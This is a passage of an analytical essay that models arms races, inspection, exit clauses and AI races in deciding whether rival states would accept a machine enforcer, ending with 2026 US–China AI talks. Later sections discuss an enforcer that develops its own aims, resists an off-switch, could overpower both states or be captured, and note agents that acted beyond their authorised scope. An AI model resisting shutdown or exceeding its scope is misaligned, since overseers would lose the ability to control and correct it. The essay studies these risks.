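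*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006) lists the cost of deterrence as a cause of war separate from shifts in power. An enforcer would still remove this cause, since A and B pay for deterrence only because neither can trust the other not to attack.

President Eisenhower described a similar worry to Secretary of State Dulles in September 1953. He wrote that the United States might have to stay ready indefinitely to hurt the Soviet Union more than the Soviet Union could hurt it, and that the expense could drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether Americans would then owe it to later generations to start the war at the best moment. The United States never started that war, although the arms race continued for more than thirty years.

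Powell's condition probably rarely holds, because a war does not always end the need for an army. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, and in 67 of them both sides settled while they could still fight. If deterrence costs 0.12 a year, A and B gain by fighting only if the war has more than an 83% chance of making their armies unnecessary. A nuclear war would also destroy far more than a fifth of what most states fight over. It is therefore easier to argue that arming is a waste an enforcer could end than that it is a common cause of war.

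The waste is large. SIPRI (2026) estimates that the world spent $2,887 billion on its militaries in 2025, equal to 2.5% of the world's output, or $352 per person. That was 2.9% more than the year before after inflation, and the United States, China and Russia accounted for 51% of the total. American spending fell that year, but Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025*, found that spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2%.

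An enforcer could not save all of this, because governments also keep armies to fight rebels and the enforcer's own weapons would cost money, though it would need fewer as the rivals disarmed. But saving even part of it would be valuable. Coe and Vaynman (2019) calculate in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that half of what the world spent on its militaries in 2016 could have ended world poverty, provided bed nets and HIV treatment to everyone who lacked them, and raised research spending by half.

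### Why states refuse inspectors

Rivals rarely agree to disarm, even if both would gain by it. The obvious explanation is that each expects the other to cheat. In the models of Powell (1993) and of Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), a state can build some weapons before its rival sees them and responds. Coe and Vaynman think this account leaves out an easy remedy. A state can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival's inspectors look wherever they like. If the inspectors would catch any breach at once, neither side needs to trust the other.

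Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspections can reveal too much. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. An inspection must be close enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the agreement. Where no inspection meets both conditions, the rivals go on arming.

Suppose A and B share the province equally and B's inspectors learn things that improve B's chance of winning a war. B still prefers the agreement as long as that chance stays below 62.5%. If it rises to 70%, attacking is worth 11.2 to B, more than its half of the province, so A will not let the inspectors in.

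Iraq's government faced a problem like this after the Gulf War of 1991. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the closest inspections. Inspectors needed to search the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that guarded him, which had concealed the programmes. Meanwhile the United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two countries would have avoided the war if inspections had not threatened the regime. Their conclusion assumes that disarmament would have satisfied the American government, which had also been trying to overthrow Saddam.

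Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in yards where spies could count them. They could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. A civilian aircraft factory could soon switch to making bombers, so checking a limit on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

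The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows that better inspection methods can help. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms, and the two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. The Americans also devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there.

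The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures how much the rivals spent, not how much they would have saved if inspection had been safe. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, blames the failure of arms control on the parties' aims rather than on the danger of inspection. The United States wants to preserve the existing order, and its rivals want to overturn it. Coe and Vaynman could reply that rivals with opposed aims still waste money by arming. Even a government that wants to be stronger than its rival should prefer to spend as little as possible on it.

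### A discreet inspector

Coe and Vaynman suggest letting a third party inspect each state and report only whether it is complying. They prove that if inspection gave away nothing useful in war, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But each state would have to trust the third party to report any cheating it found and to keep everything else from the rival's spies.

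A machine might meet these conditions better than people can. Like the missile sensor, it could report yes or no and then erase its data. Its job would be harder than the confidential referee's, because a side that cheats would hide its weapons. It would also need cameras and other equipment inside A's bases, and A would have to be sure that B had not hidden a transmitter in any of them.

An enforcer could also make leaks from inspections less dangerous, as it does when a referee examines A's strength. If a leak raises B's odds of winning to 70%, an expected penalty above 1.2 would still keep B to an even split, so A can admit inspectors. This would have helped Saddam less, because he feared a coup, and the enforcer would have had to trace the plot to a foreign government before it could punish anyone.

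Any inspector will miss some cheating, and the penalty has to make up for that. In earlier examples the attacker kept its gains even when the enforcer punished it. But the machine can destroy a hidden weapon before anyone uses it, and then the cheat gains nothing. If the chance of catching the cheat in time is q, the penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating multiplied by (1 − q)/q. This threshold equals the gain when q is 50% and nine times the gain when q is 10%.

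| Chance of being caught in time | Penalty needed if secret weapons would raise A's odds to 80% (gain of 2.8) | Penalty needed if they would raise A's odds to 95% (gain of 5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 25% | 8.4 | 15.6 |
| 10% | 25.2 | 46.8 |

A's half of the province is worth 10, so if A has nothing else to lose, the penalty cannot exceed 10. The machine must then have more than a 22% chance of catching the weaker weapons and more than a 34% chance of catching the stronger ones. Good inspection can therefore greatly reduce the force the machine needs.

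Visible arsenals would not be enough to keep the peace, though. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, modelled countries that can see each other's arms before deciding whether to attack. Unless war does very great or very little damage, the countries in the model sometimes act as doves, sometimes act as hawks and sometimes arm only to deter, and some risk of war always remains.

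### The last race

An enforcer that fixes the terms permanently makes it more valuable to be strong on the day the parties sign. If the terms follow the balance of power at that moment, an extra ten percentage points in a state's odds of winning is worth 0.08 a year forever, or 1.6 of the province's total value of 20. If the terms were renegotiated every year, the same advantage would be worth only 0.08 before the next negotiation. So states that expect a permanent enforcer have a reason to arm faster until it arrives.

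A simple model suggests how much faster. Suppose A spends a on arms, B spends b, and A's chance of winning is

aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ),

where r measures how much extra spending helps. If each side chooses the best response to the other, both spend r/4 times the difference in value between certain victory and certain defeat. With yearly terms, that difference is 0.8. If A and B each spend 0.03 a year, r must be 0.15. With permanent terms the difference is 16, so each spends 0.6 before signing, which is exactly what 0.03 a year forever is worth. The enforcer has saved them nothing, because they have paid for the whole arms race in advance.

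This result assumes that weapons bought in one year are useless the next, and that a given sum buys as much military strength in a rush as over decades. In practice, shipyards and laboratories cannot make good use of twenty years of spending in a few months. If A and B could sign within weeks, they would have little time to arm. But a standoff over the rules could last for years, giving each side time to build up its forces.

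A and B can weaken the incentive to arm before signing by choosing terms that do not depend on recent arms purchases. If they commit themselves to equal shares, neither gains by raising its chance of winning a war from 50% to 60%. Above 62.5%, however, A would do better by fighting than by signing, so a side that expected to get that far ahead could still have reason to arm. They could also base the shares on the balance of power at a date before anyone expected an enforcer. New weapons would then not improve either side's terms, but A and B would have to agree on what the balance had been.

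### How the prospect of a settlement affects arming

Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, studied a similar problem with peace talks. In their model, two states secretly decide whether to arm, then negotiate, and fight if their demands are incompatible. To apply this to the province, suppose that arming costs 0.06 a year and that an armed state beats an unarmed one 75% of the time. Without talks, each state has a 40% chance of arming. War breaks out only if both have armed, which happens 16% of the time. An armed state therefore faces a 40% risk of war, which just cancels the advantage of being armed.

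If direct talks settle one in six disputes between two armed states, arming becomes safer, so more states arm until an armed state again faces a 40% risk of war. Each state then arms 48% of the time, and war breaks out 19% of the time. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that when the cost of arming is moderate, talks that make existing disputes easier to settle lead to more arming and more war overall.

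A confidential mediator like the one in Hörner and colleagues' model avoids this effect. Because it sometimes proposes an even split to unequal rivals, unarmed states do better than they would in direct talks. Armed states do no better than they would by fighting, so fewer states arm. Although the mediator aims only to settle the current dispute, Meirowitz and colleagues prove that no institution could reduce arming further without inspecting the states or having money to reward them.

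They leave the effect of inspections to future research, and their mediator cannot enforce anything. The last two rows of the table extend the example to a machine that can inspect both sides and prevent every war. In the first, the machine gives an armed state facing an unarmed one 0.6 a year, the least the armed state would accept. In the second, the states sign an agreement to split evenly before either has armed.

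| | Chance that each state arms | Chance of war | Loss to arms and war, a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 40% | 16% | 0.080 |
| Direct talks | 48% | 19% | 0.096 |
| Confidential mediator | 36% | 11% | 0.065 |
| Enforced terms that follow strength | 100% | None | 0.120 |
| Enforced even split, agreed before arming | None | None | None |

If the enforced terms reflect each state's strength, a state gains 0.1 a year by arming, whatever its rival does. Both therefore arm, neither gets ahead, and together they lose more than they would without talks. This could still be worthwhile if war did more damage than in this example. An even split avoids both losses, provided the expected penalty for attacking is above 2. Otherwise, a state could gain by secretly arming after signing and then attacking.

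These results are theoretical, and nobody has tested them on a machine enforcer. Meirowitz and colleagues do cite evidence that the hope of foreign intervention has encouraged weaker groups to start conflicts with stronger ones. Their later paper, *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (2022), found that outsiders who indiscriminately make war less destructive increase the chance of conflict. A machine that sheltered cities from the fighting but did little to stop an attacker could have the same effect.

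### The race for advanced AI

Advanced AI could make an armed peace harder to sustain by letting armies win with little damage. If a war destroyed only 5% of the province, peace would be the worse choice for both sides even if each spent only 0.03 a year on deterrence, because a state would have 0.47 a year in peace and could expect 0.475 from war.

Limits on AI would also be difficult to inspect. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. A large data centre is hard to hide, like a warship, but the same chips can serve a bank or an army, and an observer outside cannot tell which program they are running. An inspector with enough access to find out might also be able to copy a model's weights. These would give a rival the system itself, which is much more useful than a plan of the building. A machine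 that reported only whether a state was complying would be especially useful here, if both sides could trust it.

Monitoring would have to catch secret projects quickly. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the faster a project might succeed, the more closely the other side has to watch. Suppose A could secretly start an AI project that would raise its chance of winning a war to 95%, and each year of work would reduce A's payoff by 0.1. If B discovers the project before it succeeds, the deal collapses and the two fight at even odds. Suppose also that the deal gives A 0.6 a year, the most B would concede. If the project has a 20% chance of success each year, B must be able to catch an unfinished project 17% of the time. If the chance of success is 50%, B must be able to catch it 75% of the time.

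Under an even split, perfect detection alone would not deter the faster project, because half the time A would succeed before B could respond. The enforcer would also have to be able to punish A after the project succeeded.

The incentive to race before signing is also stronger with AI. If the terms followed the balance of power, moving from even odds to 95% would be worth 7.2 to A. A rule like the one in *AI 2027*, which divides space according to relative power, favors whoever is ahead at signing. Governments would then hurry most just before the enforcer took over, when they would also need time to check the systems building it. Some of the spending would still be useful, since AI has civilian uses that missiles lack. But a state that skipped safety tests to gain a lead could endanger both sides.

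The rivals could avoid much of this by agreeing on equal shares while neither knew who would win the race. They could also stop large training runs during the negotiations, although a freeze would favour whichever side was ahead when it began. Somebody would have to verify the freeze before the enforcer existed. Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on an arms freeze in 1964 because they lacked the satellites that later made SALT I possible. The rivals might first need a less ambitious machine that could inspect but not enforce.

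## Whether rivals would accept the enforcer

Suppose A and B can both inspect the machine and would find its rules acceptable. Whether each government signs still depends on what it expects to happen if it doesn't.

### What signing is worth

If A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 50% to 80%, both sides should sign a deal for an even split, because each can expect only 8 from the war that would otherwise follow. A would give up the prospect of a stronger position next year, but without the deal B would go to war to stop A from reaching it.

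Now suppose A's chance of winning will rise only to 70%. From next year A could get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year by fighting, which is worth 11.2 then and 10.64 today. If B takes the whole yield this year and concedes 0.56 a year afterwards, it gets 1 + 0.95 × 8.8 = 9.36, more than the 8 it could expect from attacking now. So no war follows, and A refuses an even split worth 10 because it can expect at least 10.64 without it.

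Changing the terms would not help. Without an enforcer the two states already share the full 20 (10.64 plus 9.36), so any gain for one from an enforced agreement would be the other's loss. An agreement creates a surplus by preventing a war or an arms race, and here there is neither.

These figures assume that A will later settle for what it could win by fighting. If B expected A to demand nearly everything, B would attack after all, and both would again gain by signing. The table uses the same assumption for different levels of A's future strength.

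| A's chance of winning from next year | What B does without an enforcer | Least A can expect | Does A sign an even split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Settles | 9.12 | Depends on how well it expects to bargain |
| 70% | Settles | 10.64 | No |
| 78% | Settles | 11.86 | No |
| 80% | Attacks now | 8 | Yes |
| 95% | Attacks now | 8 | Yes |

A is least willing to sign when it will be almost strong enough to provoke an attack. If A could slow its growth in a way B could see, it would do better to stop at 78% than to accept equal shares.

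Savings on arms can create a surplus where no war threatens. Suppose each side has to spend 0.03 a year on its army without an enforcer. In the 70% case, A then nets 10.04 and B 8.76. An enforced split that gives A 0.51 a year and lets both disarm is worth 10.2 to A and 9.8 to B, so both gain. But if the machine costs 0.06 a year or more to run, the savings are gone.

Experts disagree about whether the United States and China are in the position of the 70% row or the 80% row. Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that AGI will not free a great power from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He argues that a disarming first strike would be extremely complex, nobody could test it in advance, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. In his view, even a state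 with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

If he is right, the rivals have less to gain from an enforcer. Suppose war would destroy 90% of the province. Even with a 95% chance of winning, A could expect only 0.095 a year from fighting, or 1.9 in total. B would have little to fear from A's rise and no reason to attack, so the enforcer could offer them only cheaper armies and some protection against a war that starts by accident or through brinkmanship. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government may still attack if it wrongly believes its rival will soon be able to disarm it, and in that case both sides would gain by signing.

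### The risk that the machine fails

If the enforcer fails, a state that relied on it may be worse off than if it had never signed. Suppose the machine has a chance r of breaking down or falling into A's hands, and that B then loses everything. An even split is worth 10 × (1 − r) to B. War now is worth 8, so B signs only if r is below 20%.

A permanent enforcer can fail in any year. If the risk is the same every year and B would lose all its later income after a failure, B can accept a risk of up to about 1.3% a year. A machine at that limit has a 50% chance of failing within 52 years, but B can still accept it because B gives little weight to losses that far in the future.

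B could also lose much more than its half of the province. If the rest of the country is worth 100 and B would lose that too in a failure, the acceptable risk over the machine's whole life falls from 20% to 1.8%.

Optimists reply that the deal only has to be better than the alternative, which is also dangerous. If a war had a 5% chance of destroying the rest of B's country, fighting would be worth only 3 to B, and B could accept a 6% risk from the machine. If A already had a 95% chance of winning, war would be worth 0.8 to B. With only the province at stake, B should then sign even if it thought the machine had a 90% chance of failing.

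The reply is right about what B will do, but it is not very reassuring, because a desperate government may accept a machine that no one ought to trust. Its signature therefore gives other countries no evidence of how safe the machine is.

The risk of capture may also look different to the two sides. Suppose A's engineers built most of the system, and everyone thinks only A could capture it. If the risk is 20%, B is indifferent between signing and fighting, while A can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 and would gladly sign. If both sides were equally likely to capture the machine, each could still expect 10, but cautious governments would dislike the gamble, and each side would have a reason to try to capture it first.

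Critics further object that a machine strong enough to bind great powers is also strong enough to rule them. In the province example, an armed enforcer needs forces equal to 52% of both states' combined to restrain a state with a decisive lead in AI. If chances of winning again follow the size of the forces, such a machine has a 51% chance of beating either of two equal states alone and a 34% chance against both together. A and B could still hope to stop it if they acted jointly. But if they trust it and each disbands half its army, the machine's chance against both rises to 51%, unless it disarms at the same pace.

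Building the enforcer into the two armies does not avoid this problem. A jointly designed successor needs no weapons of its own, but once it runs both states' forces, neither state has an independent force that could remove it.

### Bargaining with the machine itself

If the enforcer develops aims of its own, the states face a new rival, with no higher authority over both them and the machine. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining theory to conflicts between humanity and AI systems that have conflicting goals, can reason about an opponent's moves, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Peace would still be better for both sides than war, but he argues that they may fail to reach it for much the same reasons that states do.

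The machine's power may change quickly. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may learn to improve themselves. Suppose the states together have a 50% chance of defeating a wayward enforcer today but will have only a 20% chance next year. They are then in B's position, facing a rising A, and should attack at once, even if the machine sincerely offers to share.

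An obvious safeguard is an off-switch that A and B can use only together. Goldstein points out that a bargain over an off-switch is a bargain over power, because a machine that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute, much as Finland would have by giving up its islands. He makes the same point about a right to self-improvement, where even a limited concession shifts the balance of power. Engineers would therefore have to install the switch before the machine had any reason to resist, and make sure it kept working.

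The states may also misjudge their chances of winning. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into odds of victory, and people and AI have never fought a war that states could learn from. Goldstein expects some people to assume that AI systems will always be docile, which amounts to giving humans a 100% chance of winning.

Such a war could also be hard to limit. Human enemies often observe boundaries that both can recognise, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return. Goldstein models the problem as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if they fight a limited war and 0.1 if they fight a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore worthwhile for a side only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to show restraint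 too. Without familiar boundaries, neither side may be that confident. This is a reason to take seriously the case in which B loses far more than a province because the enforcer fails.

Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities, measuring them better, and giving AI systems a legitimate place in trade and democratic politics so that they have more to lose by fighting. A cap could keep an enforcer from keeping up with the states' own AI, so it would probably have to apply to everyone. He also leaves out AI systems vastly stronger than humanity, because a side that loses almost nothing by fighting has no reason to bargain. An enforcer meant to restrain rivals armed with superintelligence could well be that strong, and people would then have to rely entirely on it having the right goals.

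None of this applies to an enforcer that works as intended, since it would have no interests of its own, but governments deciding whether to sign cannot know that it will work that way.

### When a deal is possible

Rivals may refuse to sign even before anyone knows who will win the race for advanced AI, which might seem the best time to do it. Suppose they dispute a province worth 20, the winner will take all of it undamaged, and racing uses few resources. If A has a 55% chance of winning, it can expect 11 from racing, so it refuses an even split that would give it 10. B can expect 9 from racing, which is better than it would get by attacking, so the race continues.

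If A's chance rises to 70%, B can expect only 6, so it prefers to attack while the military odds are still even. The attack would leave A with 8 instead of the 14 it hoped for, so A should now accept any deal that gives it more than 8. Once B can no longer strike effectively, A has no reason to sign. In this example, the leader will accept equal shares only while its rival is frightened enough to attack and still able to. That is also when a mistake is most likely to start a war.

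Overconfidence makes an early deal harder, because two sides that each expect to win the race will both demand more than half. In their RAND essays, Sarah Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether better information would help. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because rivals in a hurry neglect safety. He also warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

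Transparency would correct the overconfidence that makes the two demands incompatible. But whichever side was ahead would also learn this, and if its government was cautious, it might then refuse an even split that it would have accepted before it knew.

Time also matters because the rivals need years to build and test the machine after they agree to have one. Suppose they share equally in the meantime. Each year there is some chance that A makes a breakthrough first, breaks the agreement and leaves B with nothing. Until that happens, B can attack at any time with an even chance of winning. The table shows the highest yearly chance of a breakthrough at which B would still rather wait than attack.

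| Years until the enforcer is ready | Highest yearly chance of a breakthrough B would tolerate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 3% |

If B thinks that A has a 10% chance of a breakthrough each year, a machine that takes three years to build comes too late, even if both would have signed an agreement had it been ready. A verified pause in A's research could preserve the chance of an agreement. Building the machine faster could also help, but would leave less time for testing.

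### The right to leave

Governments rarely bind themselves forever. The SALT I treaty limiting missile defences let either side withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a nuclear weapon.

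Many states would never sign a treaty without a withdrawal clause, even though such clauses look like a weakness. A government cannot foresee which weapons its rivals will invent, or whether it will still want the treaty in thirty years. It also knows that the other side may cheat, and does not want to be the only one complying. A credible threat to leave can persuade the others to revise terms that have become unfair.

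In the province example, an exit clause protects B from a biased enforcer. Suppose the enforcer might favour A so heavily that B gets only 0.1 a year. If B can never leave, it should sign only if the chance of such bias is below 25%. If B can leave after a year and still fight at even odds, it can accept a chance of up to 87%. But B must keep its army to have that option, which reduces what the two states save by disarming.

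The same clause lets a rising A leave as soon as it is strong enough. If A's chance of winning will rise to 80%, B needs 24 years of enforcement, as before, and so at least 24 years' notice. But that would also bind B to a bad machine for 24 years, and the highest risk B could accept from the machine would drop to 32%. No notice period protects B well against both A's leaving and a bad machine.

The parties could instead allow an exit only when both agree. This would work if the machine harmed both of them and did not resist being switched off. But if it favoured A, A would veto B's request to exit.

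A permanent enforcer would give states no way to leave. The US Constitution similarly has no procedure for a state to leave, and when eleven states declared in 1860 and 1861 that they were leaving, the federal government fought a four-year war to keep them in. Few people now regret the outcome, because it ended slavery. But the example shows that a union without an exit can prevent wars between its members only while no member tries to leave, or while the central authority can stop one that does with little fighting.

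### States and people outside the deal

A settlement can benefit both signatories at someone else's expense. Suppose a small neighbour, C, owns a valley that yields 0.2 a year. For now neither A nor B takes it, because each would help C against the other. If A and B sign an enforced agreement to divide the valley as well as the province, each gains 2 from C's land, as much as each gains by avoiding war. C loses everything and cannot stop them. Germany and the Soviet Union made such a bargain in August 1939, when a secret protocol divided much of eastern Europe between them. It assigned Finland to the Soviet sphere three months before the Winter War.

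Small states also have much to gain from peace between large ones, because a nuclear war would harm countries that weren't fighting in it. An enforcer could protect small states' borders too, but only if someone insisted on it while the large states were writing the rules.

Some proposals would leave out most countries on purpose. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also RAND contributors, think that ordinary arms control cannot work for AI because inspectors would need access to too many military and economic secrets. They propose what Kreps and colleagues call an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would enforce standards that make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. A small group can agree faster than a universal conference, but it can also write standards that suit its members.

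China has presented itself as an advocate for the countries outside such a group. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping warned in July 2026 that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities. He also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries. Access to software would not give a small country a say in a settlement between the great powers.

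Citizens of A and B may also do badly, because their rulers do the bargaining. Suppose A's ruler keeps a fifth of the country's income and has a 10% chance of losing office every year. Half the province would be worth about 0.69 to the ruler, but 2 if the enforcer also guaranteed the ruler's position for good. The ruler would therefore accept a share of just over 0.17 a year in return for that guarantee, although the country as a whole could get 0.4 by fighting. B would gladly accept these terms. If both rulers wanted such protection, the machine could keep the peace while preventing both peoples from ever removing their governments.

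Requiring legislatures to approve the agreement would make this harder where legislatures are independent. The treaty could also forbid the machine to intervene in domestic politics, but then wars that begin there would still occur.

Nobody can ask future generations for their consent. If the machine failed after fifty years, the people alive then would bear a loss that B gave little weight to when deciding, and if the arrangement were locked in, they could not change it.

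### How things stood in late 2026

In September 2026 Xi made a state visit to Washington, where China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel to report serious incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Chinese-language report, says that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had chaired the first round that month, and that the governments set the next one for 27 November.

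In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Such talks might make each side less likely to misread the other's intentions, and a habit of sharing test methods could help if the two countries ever wanted to examine a machine together. But the talks don't limit what either country may build, and neither country faces a penalty for staying silent about an incident.

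Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. A Czech article, volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, adds that China's summary mentioned keeping AI under human control but included no specific military limits. Washington has not explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole, and neither government has published a way to check compliance. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had reached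 a narrower understanding that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

Taken literally, the Shenzhen understanding rules out a machine that decides by itself to punish a great power by force. The rivals could require human approval for each punishment, but they would have to agree on who gives it. If each rival could veto action against itself, the enforcer would deter none of them. A panel from other countries could give the approval, but its members might be as reluctant to act as human guarantors have often been. A machine that only inspected and reported would avoid this problem.

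American leaders have also said that they do not want to slow down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports. Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He thought China was probably many years behind in making its own advanced chips, and the Commerce Department had tightened limits on its access to American ones that same week. A government that believes this has little reason to accept equal shares, just as A had little reason to at 70%. But public statements are a poor guide to what a government would accept in private, because a state that wants good terms has reason to sound confident.

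Trump and Xi rely heavily on their personal relationship. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that as long as both of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But neither man can bind his successor, which is the weakness an enforcer would be meant to correct.

The technology gave both governments reasons for caution. During 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had acted beyond their authorised scope. The developers could still stop and investigate these agents, which were not enforcing treaties. But an armed enforcer would have to stay within its instructions for decades, under pressure from states that would gain by misleading it.

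An armed enforcer would require a state to hand part of its military power to a machine. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, and that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.
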